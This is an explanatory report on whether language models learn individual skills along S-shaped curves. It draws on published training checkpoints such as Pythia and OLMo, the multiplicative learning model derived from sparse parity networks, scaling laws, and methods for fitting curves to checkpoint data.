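# Do language models learn skills along S-shaped curves? Tests on saved training checkpoints

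## Skills, checkpoints and the question of shape

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token in a text. A token is a common word, a fragment of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. In pretraining, the long first phase of training, the network processes a large body of text in batches. After each batch, an optimiser slightly adjusts the parameters (the network's internal numbers) to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Each adjustment is a training step. The network is trained only to predict the next token, and in doing so it has to learn spelling, verb agreement, the capital of Peru and how to copy a name from two paragraphs back.

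The score for a single prediction is its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that occurred. With natural logarithms, a token that had probability 1/2 costs 0.69 and a token that had probability 1/1000 costs 6.9. The cross-entropy loss is the average surprisal over N tokens:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens)

This loss usually falls smoothly over training steps. This report looks at the individual skills behind it. A skill here means an ability measured by one defined set of test items, such as copying a string or predicting the word "eat" where it belongs. Its learning curve is the accuracy, probability or loss on those items over the course of training. One simple theory, worked out on small networks that learn parity problems, predicts that every such curve is S-shaped. In this multiplicative model, a skill's strength is a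 product of trainable parameters, so growth in one factor speeds growth in the other. Progress is slow while both factors are small, then fast, and it levels off when there is nothing left to learn.

### What a smooth loss can hide

Suppose that three skills each govern 1% of the tokens in a test text, and that predictions of the other 97% improve gradually. Between two neighbouring measurements, the surprisal of each skill's tokens falls from 6 to 1, which means their probability rises from about 1 in 400 to more than 1 in 3.

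| Measurement | Copying | Verb agreement | Capital cities | Everything else | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3.00 | 3.09 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 2.90 | 2.94 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 2.82 | 2.82 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.76 | 2.71 |

The last column falls by 0.15, 0.12 and 0.11. Someone who saw only that column would describe steady learning with slightly diminishing returns, and could not tell that three skills had suddenly appeared, or in what order. Each jump changes the total by only 0.05 because so few tokens depend on that skill. With thousands of skills instead of three, the individual jumps would not be visible in the total at all.

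Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, give this as the reason loss is a poor diagnostic during training, and they connect it to an earlier hypothesis that smooth scaling curves are sums of many discrete acquisitions. But the arithmetic doesn't show that the parts are abrupt, since a smooth total is just as compatible with parts that are all smooth. Finding out which is the case requires measuring the skills one at a time, on checkpoints saved at many points in training.

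### The public checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's parameters saved at a known point in training. Most developers publish only the last one, but a few groups publish the whole series. Nearly everything outsiders know about learning curves in real language models depends on these published series.

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, built a suite for exactly this kind of study. They trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and every model read the same data in the same order. A step covers 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, about 2.1 million tokens, and the 143,000 steps of a run add up to roughly 300 billion. For each model there are 154 checkpoints: step 0, before any training; then steps 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512; then every 1,000 steps to the end. A second copy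 of the suite used a version of the Pile without near-duplicate documents. (There was also a preliminary release, without the early checkpoints and with uneven batch sizes. Biderman and colleagues retrained everything and replaced the public files in March 2023, so results on "v0" models concern different runs.)

This schedule has many checkpoints at the very start and again late in training, but few in between. Only one checkpoint, step 1,000, lies between steps 512 and 2,000. This gap matters because van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, found that Pythia models of different sizes begin to give non-random answers on standard benchmarks around step 1,000. The 1,000-step spacing can be too coarse later on as well. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tracked the probability of the correct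 token in a task where the model has to repeat a sequence of numbers. The probability stayed very small up to one checkpoint and was much higher by the next. When a rise happens entirely between two checkpoints, curve fitting cannot show whether it was a steep S, a sudden step or something else.

Van der Wal and colleagues extended the suite. A single run per size cannot show whether a skill's take-off is a property of the model or an accident of that run, so they trained nine more runs at each of five small sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters). With the originals, this makes ten seeds per size, where a seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices. Average benchmark accuracy was much the same across seeds, except that seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters had sudden spikes in loss and finished well below the rest. Runs agreed much less on individual answers. On a scale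 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two runs of the same size typically settled near 0.5. Single skills could therefore arrive at different times in different runs even when average accuracy is stable.

The OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), are larger and were trained for much longer. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes OLMo-2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, trained on 4 to 6.6 trillion tokens. There is also a 1-billion-parameter model. Training has two stages, a long one on mostly web text and a short one on selected material with a lot of mathematics. The published final version of each of the three larger models is an average of several second-stage runs, so it does not lie on any single training path and makes a doubtful last point for a learning curve.

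According to Ai2's *OLMo*, a code repository that the institute no longer updates, OLMo-2 checkpoints are available at least every 1,000 steps. The 1-billion-parameter model seems to have fewer early checkpoints. Ai2 later reran the start of its training to save a checkpoint every 1,000 steps for the first 37,000, and the page that hosts the rerun, Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, lists only steps 0, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 as also present in the original's collection. The rerun starts from the same initial parameters but is not identical to the original, because training on large clusters is not exactly repeatable. A curve that uses the rerun for early steps and the original for later ones therefore combines two slightly different models.

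OLMo-3's checkpoints have a similar gap at the start. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in the first stage and on different data in two further stages. It reports that all intermediate checkpoints were released. But *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which studies the 7-billion-parameter model, points out that no checkpoints are available from the phase in which word forms begin to improve. The checkpoints it lists go from step 0 straight to step 1,000, by which time the model has read about 4 billion tokens. In Pythia, the preference for sentences like "He wears boots" over ones like "He wears boot" starts to grow before 100 million tokens.

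Two more series come from LLM360, a project that publishes training data and code along with its models. Amber, with 7 billion parameters, was trained on 1.3 trillion tokens, mainly natural language, and has 360 published checkpoints. Crystal, the same size, was trained in phases on 1.4 trillion tokens of English and program code. LLM360 provides separate data and settings for each phase.

All of these series were still open to download from Hugging Face, the main host for open models, in the second half of 2026.

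### What changes along with what

Explaining why one model learns a skill before another requires knowing what else differs between the two models, as well as having their checkpoints.

| Comparison | Stays the same | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, across sizes | Data, data order, tokenizer, batch size, number of steps | Size; peak learning rate |
| Pythia, across the ten seeds | Size, source data, all settings | Initial parameters and the make-up of every batch, together |
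| Pythia, original against deduplicated | Sizes, settings, number of steps | Duplicates; the smaller text also goes round about 1.5 times |
| OLMo-2, 7 to 32 billion | Tokenizer, first-stage data mix | Size, peak learning rate, length of schedule, total tokens; in part batch size |
| Amber against Crystal | Parameter count | Data mix, division into phases, training settings |
| Pythia against OLMo | Very little | Data, tokenizer, architecture, batch size, schedule |

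The cleanest comparison comes from a small set of extra runs at 160 million parameters, listed on the model page *pythia 160m seed1* from EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia. Three runs vary only the data order and three vary only the initial parameters, so they can separate the effects of two sources of randomness that the ordinary seed runs combine.

Even the Pythia models differ in learning rate as well as size. The learning rate sets how far the parameters move at each step, and its peak falls by a factor of about eight, from 0.001 in the smallest model to 0.00012 in the largest. The lower rate probably slows the large models early in training, so if they still learn a skill sooner, the learning rate is unlikely to be the reason. The same argument doesn't apply to OLMo-2, because its peak rate doesn't change consistently with size. It is 0.0003 at 7 billion parameters, 0.0009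 at 13 billion and 0.0006 at 32 billion.

In Pythia, a training step is the same number of tokens for every model. In OLMo-2, a step is about 2.1 million tokens for the 1-billion-parameter model, 4.2 million for the 7-billion and 8.4 million for the 13-billion, so the 13-billion model could learn a skill in fewer steps than the 7-billion one and still need more text. Comparisons across OLMo-2 sizes therefore have to state whether they count steps or tokens.

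Differences between families are even harder to interpret. A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens, and OLMo-2 has a new one with a larger vocabulary. A word that is one token in one family may be two in another, so "the probability of the word" is not the same measurement in both. When a skill appears at different times in Pythia and OLMo, the data, tokenizer and schedule are all possible causes. Agreement between families is easier to interpret. If skills appear in the same order despite these differences, the order probably does not depend on any one of them.

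### The logistic curve

The S-shape in question has a formula. With x for training time and y for the measured skill,

y = F + (C − F) / (1 + exp(−k(x − m)))

F is the floor, the level before anything has been learned. On a multiple-choice test with four options it is about 25%, not zero. C is the ceiling, where the curve ends up. The midpoint m is the time at which the skill is halfway from floor to ceiling, and the slope k is the steepness there: the climb from 10% to 90% of the way takes about 4.4/k units of time. With a midpoint at step 3,000 and k at 0.002 per step, that climb lasts some 2,200 steps, and exactly three Pythia checkpoints fall on it. (Whether x should be steps or their logarithm makes a real difference to the fit.)

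Far below the midpoint, the logistic curve's height above the floor grows by a constant factor per unit of time, as expected if a skill grew in proportion to the amount already there. This is why the multiplicative model is paired with the logistic curve. The curve is also symmetrical, so it approaches the ceiling in the same way that it leaves the floor, and it never falls, though real curves sometimes do. Van der Wal and colleagues saw benchmark accuracy drop between steps 10,000 and 100,000 in all but the largest of their five model sizes, with the biggest drops in the smallest models.

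A skill's ceiling affects what counts as having learned it. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, Biderman and colleagues report a final accuracy of 18.5% for the 70-million-parameter model and 70.5% for the 12-billion-parameter one. Under an absolute emergence threshold of, say, 50% correct, the small model never acquires the skill, but under a relative threshold of half the model's own best score, it acquires the skill at about 9%, a level at which the large model would not yet count as having started. Below, take-off time means the point at which a skill reaches half its final strength, except where a study defines it differently, as several do.

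Three questions apply to every case:

1. Is the skill's learning curve S-shaped, or does it have some other form, such as a straight climb, a single jump, or a rise and a fall?
2. What sets the take-off time: how often the skill is useful in the training data, the size of the model, the seed, or something else?
3. Does the multiplicative model explain both?

A yes to the first question is only weak evidence for a yes to the third. If a hundred test items each switch abruptly from wrong to right, most of them around step 5,000 and a few much earlier or later, their average accuracy will follow an S-curve without any multiplicative process. The training schedule can have a similar effect. In Pythia, the learning rate climbs from near zero over roughly the first 2,000 steps, and anything learned in that period will start slowly for that reason alone. The curves support the multiplicative model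 only where it also predicts the timing correctly, with frequent skills taking off before rare ones by about the predicted margin.

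## Sparse parity networks, where the prediction comes from

The idea that frequent skills take off first, and by a specific margin, comes from a toy problem that involves no language. The parity of a string of bits is whether it contains an even or odd number of ones. In a sparse parity problem, only a few positions in the string count, and a network has to learn from examples which ones they are. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) combined many such tasks in one data set, which they called multitask sparse parity. Each input begins with control bits, which are all 0 except for a single 1 that marks the task. The task bits that follow are random, and the answer is the parity of a few of them.

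In a version with three tasks and nine task bits, task 1 depends on positions 1, 4 and 8, task 2 on positions 2, 5 and 6, and task 3 on positions 3, 7 and 9. The right answer for a task is +S if its three positions hold an even number of ones and −S if they hold an odd number, where S is a fixed number.

| Control bits | Task bits | Bits that count | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 101110001 | 1, 1, 0 | +S |
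| 010 | 101110001 | 0, 1, 0 | −S |
| 010 | 101100001 | 0, 0, 0 | +S |
| 001 | 101110001 | 1, 0, 1 | +S |

The first two rows have the same task bits and opposite answers, because the control bits point to different positions. The third row changes one bit from the second, which reverses the answer to task 2. A network that had found only two of the three relevant positions would still be right only half the time, since the third bit is random.

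Each task is one skill, and the k-th most common task appears with a frequency p proportional to 1/k^(α+1), where the experimenter chooses α. With five tasks and α = 0.6, the shares are about 59%, 20%, 10%, 6% and 5%. Unlike with English text, the experimenter knows exactly which skills exist and how common each one is, and can make them all equally hard.

### A skill as a product of two numbers

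Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, replaced the network with something simple enough to solve on paper. Their multilinear model, which is the multiplicative model in its original form, starts out with the correct function for every skill built in. The function g₁ equals +1 or −1 on inputs that belong to skill 1, according to the parity of the relevant bits, and 0 on all other inputs. The functions g₂, g₃ and so on do the same for the other skills. The model's output is

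f = a₁b₁g₁ + a₂b₂g₂ + a₃b₃g₃ + …

The model only has to learn how strongly to express each skill. A skill's strength is R = ab, and the model has fully learned the skill when R = S. A real network has no such a and b, so Nam and colleagues measured its skill strength by multiplying the network's output by g and averaging over 20,000 inputs of that skill. If a network outputs +2 when the right answer is +5, and −2 when it is −5, its strength is 2 out of 5.

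Training minimises the squared error, which for one skill is ½(S − R)². The total loss is the sum of these terms, each weighted by the skill's frequency p. No input belongs to two skills, so each pair a, b affects only its own term and the skills can be solved one at a time.

Gradient descent moves every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. For a single skill, with learning rate η, this gives

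da/dt = η p b (S − ab)

db/dt = η p a (S − ab)

The speed of a depends on b, and the speed of b depends on a. The product rule then gives the speed of the skill itself:

dR/dt = b·da/dt + a·db/dt = η p (a² + b²)(S − R)

If a and b start out equal and positive, they stay equal, because their equations are mirror images. Then a² + b² is the same as 2ab, or 2R, and

dR/dt = 2ηp R (S − R)

So a skill grows in proportion to how much of it is already there, R, and to how much is still missing, S − R. The easiest way to solve the equation is to follow the ratio of the two, R/(S − R). The logarithm of this ratio changes at the rate S/(R(S − R)) times dR/dt, and after cancelling, that is just 2ηpS, a constant. The logarithm climbs in a straight line from its starting value, and turning this back into an equation for R gives

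R(t) = S / (1 + (S/R₀ − 1)·exp(−2ηpSt))

where R₀ is the strength at the start. This is the logistic curve with floor 0, ceiling S and slope k = 2ηpS.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) found this solution before the parity problem was introduced. Their paper, *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studies deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear step between them. Such a network can only compute a linear function of its input, but its learning is nonlinear because the layers' weights are multiplied together. Saxe and colleagues broke the relation between inputs and outputs into independent patterns and showed that each pattern's strength follows the equation above. The time needed to learn a pattern is inversely proportional to how strongly it correlates input with output. They also simulated networks that started from small random weights, which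 do not exactly meet the conditions of the proof. The formula approximated learning reasonably well in the linear networks and in a nonlinear one, though they warned that the agreement for the nonlinear network probably depends on the problem.

The derivation assumes that a and b start equal and that there are only two factors. If a begins much larger than b, training changes almost only b, and R approaches S without a slow phase at the beginning. In *Position*, Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) treat this imbalance as the switch between S-shaped and nearly linear learning. With three equal factors instead of two, the general equation of Saxe and colleagues becomes dR/dt = 3ηp R^(4/3)(S − R) in the notation used here. The curve is still S-shaped, but it isn't logistic, because it stays low for longer and then rises more suddenly. Language models have dozens of layers, so two may not be the right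 number of factors for them.

### Half-time, width and log-time slope

Setting R to S/2 gives the take-off time:

half-time = ln(S/R₀ − 1) / (2ηpS)

Among skills that start at the same strength, learning time is inversely proportional to frequency. A skill that is ten times rarer takes ten times as long to learn.

The width of the rise, from 10% to 90% of full strength, is 4.39/k as for any logistic curve, and here k is 2ηpS. Dividing the width by the half-time removes the frequency and the learning rate:

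width / half-time = 4.39 / ln(S/R₀ − 1)

Rare skills therefore rise more slowly than common ones, but their curves have the same proportions. Multiplying time by a constant only shifts a curve to the right on a logarithmic time axis, so the curves for all the skills are shifted copies of one curve. The log-time slope at the midpoint of that curve is ln(S/R₀ − 1).

Suppose a skill starts at a thousandth of its final strength. Then ln(S/R₀ − 1) is ln 999, or 6.9, so the log-time slope is 6.9 and the width is 0.64 of the half-time. With η = 0.05 and S = 1, two skills of different frequency look like this:

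| | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of full strength | step 471 | step 4,710 |
| Half-time | step 691 | step 6,907 |
| 90% of full strength | step 910 | step 9,104 |
| Width | 439 steps | 4,394 steps |
| Width / half-time | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Log-time slope | 6.9 | 6.9 |

At step 691, when the common skill is half learned, the rare one has been growing exponentially from the start but has only gone from 0.001 to 0.002, which is still far too weak to notice. In both columns the 90% step is 1.93 times the 10% step, so most of a skill's rise happens within one doubling of training time. Pythia's checkpoints before step 512 are a doubling apart, so if a skill rose this way in that period, at most one checkpoint would fall on the main part of its rise.

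The starting strength affects the curve's shape only logarithmically. Starting at one millionth instead of one thousandth raises the log-time slope to 13.8 and reduces the width to 0.32 of the half-time. A shallow slope is harder to explain, because a log-time slope of 2 would mean that the skill began at 12% of its final strength and so was already partly present before training.

These predictions are about strength, and other measures of the same skill can behave differently. The skill's squared loss falls to half its initial value when R is only 0.29 of S, which in the example happens at 87% of the half-time. The multilinear model starts with a small positive R, so its outputs have the correct sign from the beginning, and its accuracy would be 100% before any training if only the sign were tested.

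If a network's skills took off in order of frequency, with half-times proportional to 1/p, that would not be enough to show that it follows the multiplicative model, because a linear model produces the same pattern. Nam and colleagues also solved this linear model, which has a single weight w for each skill in place of the product ab. Starting from zero, its solution is R = S(1 − exp(−ηpt)), which has no slow phase. Its half-time is ln 2/(ηp), also inversely proportional to frequency, and its curves are also shifted copies of each other on a log-time axis. They look S-shaped on that axis because the logarithm stretches out the earliest steps. The two models can be distinguished by steepness. The linear model has a log-time slope of about 1.4 at its midpoint and a width of 3.2 half-times, compared with 6.9 and 0.64 for the multiplicative model in the example above. An S on a logarithmic axis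 is therefore evidence for the multiplicative model only if it is also steep enough.

The number of parameters does not appear in any of these formulas. A multilinear model with N pairs of parameters contains the N most common skills. It never learns the others, however long it trains, but the skills it does contain take off at the same step whatever N is. The learning rate does affect the timing, since the half-time is proportional to 1/η. Taken literally, the formula implies that Pythia's larger models, which have lower learning rates, should acquire the same skills later. Michaud and colleagues' theory also treats size purely as capacity, which they list as a limitation because larger networks learn more efficiently in practice. Of the theory's predictions, the one about size looks most likely to fail on language models.

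### One constant, five curves

Nam and colleagues tested the formula on an ordinary network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons. Each of the five skills was the parity of three bits out of 32, with α = 0.6. They trained the network by plain stochastic gradient descent for 30,000 steps, with 4,000 fresh examples at each step, and measured every skill's strength every 50 steps.

Unlike the multilinear model, this network has to discover the skills. To allow for the delay, the team multiplied the rate in the exponent by a constant, B², and fitted that constant to a network trained on only one skill. The best fit was B² = 1/22, so having to discover the skill makes learning about 22 times slower. The team adjusted nothing else for the five-skill network. Given equal starting strengths, the formula puts the second skill's half-time at 3.0 times the first's and the fifth skill's at 13 times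 the first's. Over at least ten runs, the network's skills emerged close to the predicted times.

Predicting five curves with one constant is impressive, but it is made easier by the fact that all five skills are three-bit parities, so they are equally hard to discover and can share a value of B². *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, 2022) found that networks learn a single sparse parity abruptly, after a number of steps that grows very quickly with the number of relevant bits. The network gradually amplifies the relevant positions while the loss looks flat. A data set that mixed two-bit and four-bit parities would presumably need a different constant for each kind, and a network might well learn a common four-bit skill after a rare two-bit one.

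Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, build this into their theory, in which the time to acquire a skill is its complexity divided by its frequency, and the complexity depends on which skills the network already has. They trained a network on 64 two-bit parities of different frequencies. It learned the more common tasks earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and time of learning (−1 would be a perfect ordering). So even with task complexity matched, something other than frequency affected the order. The average loss over all 64 tasks took 22.6 times as long to make its transition as the median task did, which shows that a smooth average can hide much faster transitions in individual tasks.

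Nam and colleagues also trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on five skills with α = 0.9. They measured when each skill emerged, defined as the step where it reached 5% of full strength. If emergence time is proportional to 1/p, the k-th skill should emerge at a time proportional to k^1.9, so the fifth skill should take about 21 times as long to emerge as the first. Emergence times over five runs followed this pattern. The individual curves also looked S-shaped, but the team did not predict them from a calibrated formula as it had for the simpler network.

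The proportionality did not hold in an earlier experiment with a different training method. Michaud and colleagues trained on 500 three-bit tasks with cross-entropy loss and Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's steps according to the recent size of its gradients. The time to learn a task was proportional to p^−0.81 rather than p^−1, so a task ten times rarer took about 6.5 times as long. They left the cause open. Adam is a plausible cause, since its rescaling can partly make up for the weak gradients of a rare skill, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. Developers normally train language models with cross-entropy and Adam or a close relative, so an exponent somewhat closer to zero than −1 would not be surprising in a language model.

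The formula also gets the shape of the curve consistently wrong. In the experiments of Nam and colleagues, the network begins to learn each skill at about the predicted time but takes longer than predicted to finish, because it needs several hidden neurons to express one parity. Each neuron's contribution follows its own nearly logistic curve, and some are slower than others. In a worked example with three neurons, the third took roughly twice as long as the other two, so their sum starts like a logistic curve and ends with a long tail. Real skill curves should therefore be lopsided, even in a setting that suits the theory well.

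### Too little data, too few neurons

Training time is not the only resource that can run out. If the network trains to the end on a fixed data set, the question becomes how many examples of a skill the set has to contain. For the multilinear model the answer is one, because the skill function is already built in. A real network needs enough examples to find the relevant bits. Nam and colleagues extended the model by splitting each skill function into D_c independent pieces that it has to learn from data. With d examples of the skill, the final strength is

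R = S(1 − √(1 − d/D_c)) for d below D_c, and R = S from there on.

A value of D_c = 800, fitted on one skill, also described the five-skill network. At this value, a skill reaches only 29% of its full strength after 400 examples and full strength after 800. With the frequencies above, the data set would need about 1,350 examples to contain 800 of the most common skill, and about 17,700 to contain 800 of the rarest.

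The network learned the skill more abruptly than the extended model did. With far fewer than 800 examples, the model already learns a little of the skill, while the network learns almost nothing. Nam and colleagues suspect that the network treats a handful of examples of a rare skill as noise in the more common skills. The model can't reproduce this effect because it treats each skill as entirely separate.

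The third resource is width. A single hidden neuron can't express a three-bit parity, and the team found that about four neurons per skill fitted the one-skill network. If the most common skills get neurons first, ten neurons are enough for two skills and half of a third. In ten runs at that width, eight learned the first two skills almost fully and reached between 0.52 and 0.92 of full strength on the third. Another run skipped the third skill and learned the fourth to 0.78. The last run barely learned the second skill, reaching only 0.04. These runs used Adam, because plain gradient descent tends to get stuck in such narrow networks. Networks evidently tend to favor common skills, but an unlucky start can override this, so two seeds may end up with different sets of skills when capacity is tight.

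### From single skills to the total loss

The parity problem was originally meant to explain scaling laws, the observation that a model's total loss falls as a power of training time, data or size. If the network learns skills one after another in order of frequency, then by time T it has learned every skill with a half-time below T. The half-time of the k-th skill is proportional to k^(α+1), so the number of skills learned is proportional to T^(1/(α+1)). The remaining loss comes from the skills not yet learned, and once the network has learned K skills, the total frequency of the rest is proportional to K^(−α). The loss therefore falls as T^(−α/(α+1)).

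| Limiting resource | Loss falls as | With α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Training time T | T^(−α/(α+1)) | T^(−0.375) |
| Number of examples D | D^(−α/(α+1)) | D^(−0.375) |
| Number of parameters N | N^(−α) | N^(−0.6) |
| Compute C = T × N | C^(−α/(α+2)) | C^(−0.23) |

The last row assumes the best split of compute between training time and model size, which is to train just long enough to learn the rarest skill the model has room for. Nam and colleagues derived all four exponents for the multilinear model, along with the constant factors and error bounds.

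Real networks roughly follow the pattern. In the experiments of Michaud and colleagues, the loss fell as a power of each resource, but it fell faster with training steps than predicted. At α = 0.4, the predicted exponent for steps was 0.29 and the measured exponent was 0.45. The weaker dependence on frequency, p^−0.81, explains only part of the gap, since it alone raises the prediction to about 0.35. Minniti and colleagues used parity tasks arranged in a hierarchy. Their measured exponents were within 6% of the predictions for network width and between 10% and 27% off for data, and the data fits were sensitive to which part of the curve was used.

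None of this helps decide whether skills follow S-curves, because the linear model, in which every skill starts to improve at step 1, has the same exponents. The exponents come from the power law in the frequencies and the independence of the skills, and don't depend on the product ab. A language model whose loss follows a clean power law could be learning its skills either way.

### What the derivation assumes

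Four assumptions do most of the work, and language models break all of them to some degree.

- **Independent skills.** Every input in the parity problem calls on exactly one skill, and learning one skill neither helps nor hinders another. The next token of an English sentence may depend on grammar, word frequency and a name mentioned earlier, all at once. If a skill can't begin until another is in place, its take-off time depends on more than its own frequency.

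- **Squared loss.** The ceiling S exists because squared error penalises an answer that is too large as well as one that is too small. Cross-entropy always rewards more confidence. For a task with two possible answers, the derivation then leads to dR/dt = 2ηpR/(1 + e^R), where R is now the log-odds that the network gives to the right answer. It grows exponentially at first and then ever more slowly, without a ceiling. The probability of the right answer still follows an S, but one with a drawn-out upper half.

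- **Plain gradient descent.** The formula needs small steps, a constant learning rate and equal factors at the start. Language models train with adaptive optimisers and a learning rate that first rises and then falls. A changing rate is easy to correct for if every skill feels it equally, by replacing ηt with the sum of the learning rates so far. Adam's rescaling is harder to handle, since it differs from one parameter to the next and from one moment to another.

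- **Skills supplied in advance.** The multilinear model only turns up the strength of functions that it already has, while a network has to construct them. Some theory suggests that this matters less than it seems. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, analysed a two-layer network that has to recover many hidden directions in its input. Each direction still has its own sharp transition time, and the total loss still follows a smooth power law.

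Nam and colleagues speculate that supplying the skills does so little harm in the parity networks because common skills develop much faster than rare ones. In their account, the network finishes learning one skill before starting the next, so the skills don't interfere. The formula implies that this requires large enough differences in frequency. If skills start at a thousandth of full strength, one reaches 90% before the next reaches 10% only if it is at least 1.93 times as common. In the five-skill experiment, the first skill is 3.0 times as common as the second, but the fourth is only 1.4 times as common as the fifth, so the rises of those last two would overlap at that starting strength. A smaller start would separate them further. But in a language model with thousands of skills of nearly equal frequency, no realistic starting strength would keep them all apart, and many would form in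 the same parameters at the same time.

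## How a curve is fitted to checkpoints

Researchers fit the curve to a small table with one row per checkpoint. Each row records how far training had got and how well the model did on a fixed set of test items. Fitting a curve to these points takes only a few lines of code. It is harder to decide what to measure, what to count as time, which curves to compare and how much noise to expect.

### What to measure

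One workable method, from Chang and Bergen's *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021), is to fit a sigmoid to each word's surprisal over training. They trained four language models of different designs and tracked 611 English words from a checklist of children's early vocabulary. At about 200 points in training, they averaged each word's surprisal over up to 512 of its occurrences in held-out text. Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025), in *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models*, object that this measure covers only the places where a word belongs. A model that always predicted "the" would seem to have mastered it. They therefore also measure a word's surprisal where a different word comes next.

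The scoring rule can matter as much as the choice of items. Suppose the skill is reproducing a string of ten tokens. The model samples each token, and at training step t it picks the right one with probability t/(t + 1,000).

| Step | Probability per token | Surprisal per token | All ten right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 2.40 | 0.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 4,000 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 11% |
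| 14,000 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 91% |

The probability rises fastest at the very start and never has a slow phase. Exact-match accuracy is the tenth power of this probability, and that alone keeps it near zero for the first thousand steps before it climbs. Nam and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that sudden emergence may depend on the measure. Anyone who fits exact-match accuracy should fit the probability as well. If the probability also has a plateau, exact-match scoring can't be the whole cause of the plateau in accuracy.

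Surprisal distorts the shape in the other direction, by removing the slow start. If a probability follows a logistic curve from near 0 to 1, its surprisal is ln(1 + exp(−k(t − m))), which falls in almost a straight line until the midpoint and then flattens out. So a skill can't be logistic in both measures on the same time axis. The multiplicative model's prediction is about strength, which probability usually approximates better than surprisal does.

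### Steps or their logarithm

The multiplicative model predicts a logistic curve in ordinary time. Many studies instead plot skills against the logarithm of time, because some skills appear at step 500 and others at step 50,000. A logistic curve in log time is

y = F + (C − F) / (1 + (m/t)^β)

where F and C are the floor and ceiling as before, m is the midpoint in steps and β is the log-time slope. On a logarithmic axis every such curve is a symmetrical S. In ordinary time it need not be an S at all.

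With β = 1, F = 0 and C = 1, the formula reduces to t/(t + m), which is the per-token probability in the table above. Its slope, m/(t + m)², is highest at t = 0 and falls from then on, so the curve is concave and has no initial plateau or take-off. For larger β, the curve is steepest in ordinary time when the skill has completed a fraction (β − 1)/(2β) of its rise.

| Log-time slope β | Steepest point in ordinary time | Time at 90% ÷ time at 10% |
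|---|---|---|
| 1 | At the very start | 81 |
| 2 | 25% of the way up | 9 |
| 4 | 38% of the way up | 3 |
| 6.9 | 43% of the way up | 1.9 |

A good logistic fit in log time is weak evidence of a delayed take-off unless the slope is also known. The fit leaves out step 0 because the logarithm of 0 is undefined, but the score at step 0 is still a useful estimate of the curve's floor.

For steep rises, the choice between ordinary time and log time hardly affects the fit. A logistic curve with rate k and midpoint m in ordinary time has slope km in log time at its midpoint. If km is 6.9, this curve and a log-time curve with the same midpoint and slope differ by at most about 3.4 percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100. Telling them apart requires a standard error of one point or less, which takes roughly a thousand test items.

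### Warm-up, decay and Adam

When the learning rate changes during training, the natural measure of time for the multiplicative model is the sum of the learning rates so far. *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) uses the same kind of quantity, called "intrinsic time".

Learning-rate warm-up makes a curve look steeper when training is measured in steps. If the rate rises linearly over 2,000 steps, roughly as in Pythia, the model has had the equivalent of only 250 steps at the full rate by step 1,000, and 1,000 by step 2,000. The cumulative learning rate grows as the square of the step number, so during warm-up any log-time slope measured in steps is twice the slope measured in cumulative learning rate. A concave curve with a slope of 1 would become an S-shaped curve with a slope of 2, and the linear model's midpoint slope of about 1.4 would appear to be about 2.8.

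Learning-rate decay is harder to correct for. Tissue and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, found that cumulative learning rate, the area under the learning-rate curve, does not describe a language model's loss by itself. They needed a second term for the extra improvement while the rate is falling. A lower rate lets less random noise into the parameters, so a skill that improves late in training may be improving because there is less noise, not because the model is learning more of it. Cumulative learning rate is therefore a better measure of training progress for early skills than for late ones.

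It also can't correct for Adam, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradient and so makes up for much of a rare skill's disadvantage. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text and grouped the tokens by frequency. Gradient descent made little or no progress on the rare groups, while Adam made progress on all of them. In further tests, sign descent, which uses only the sign of each gradient component, behaved much like Adam.

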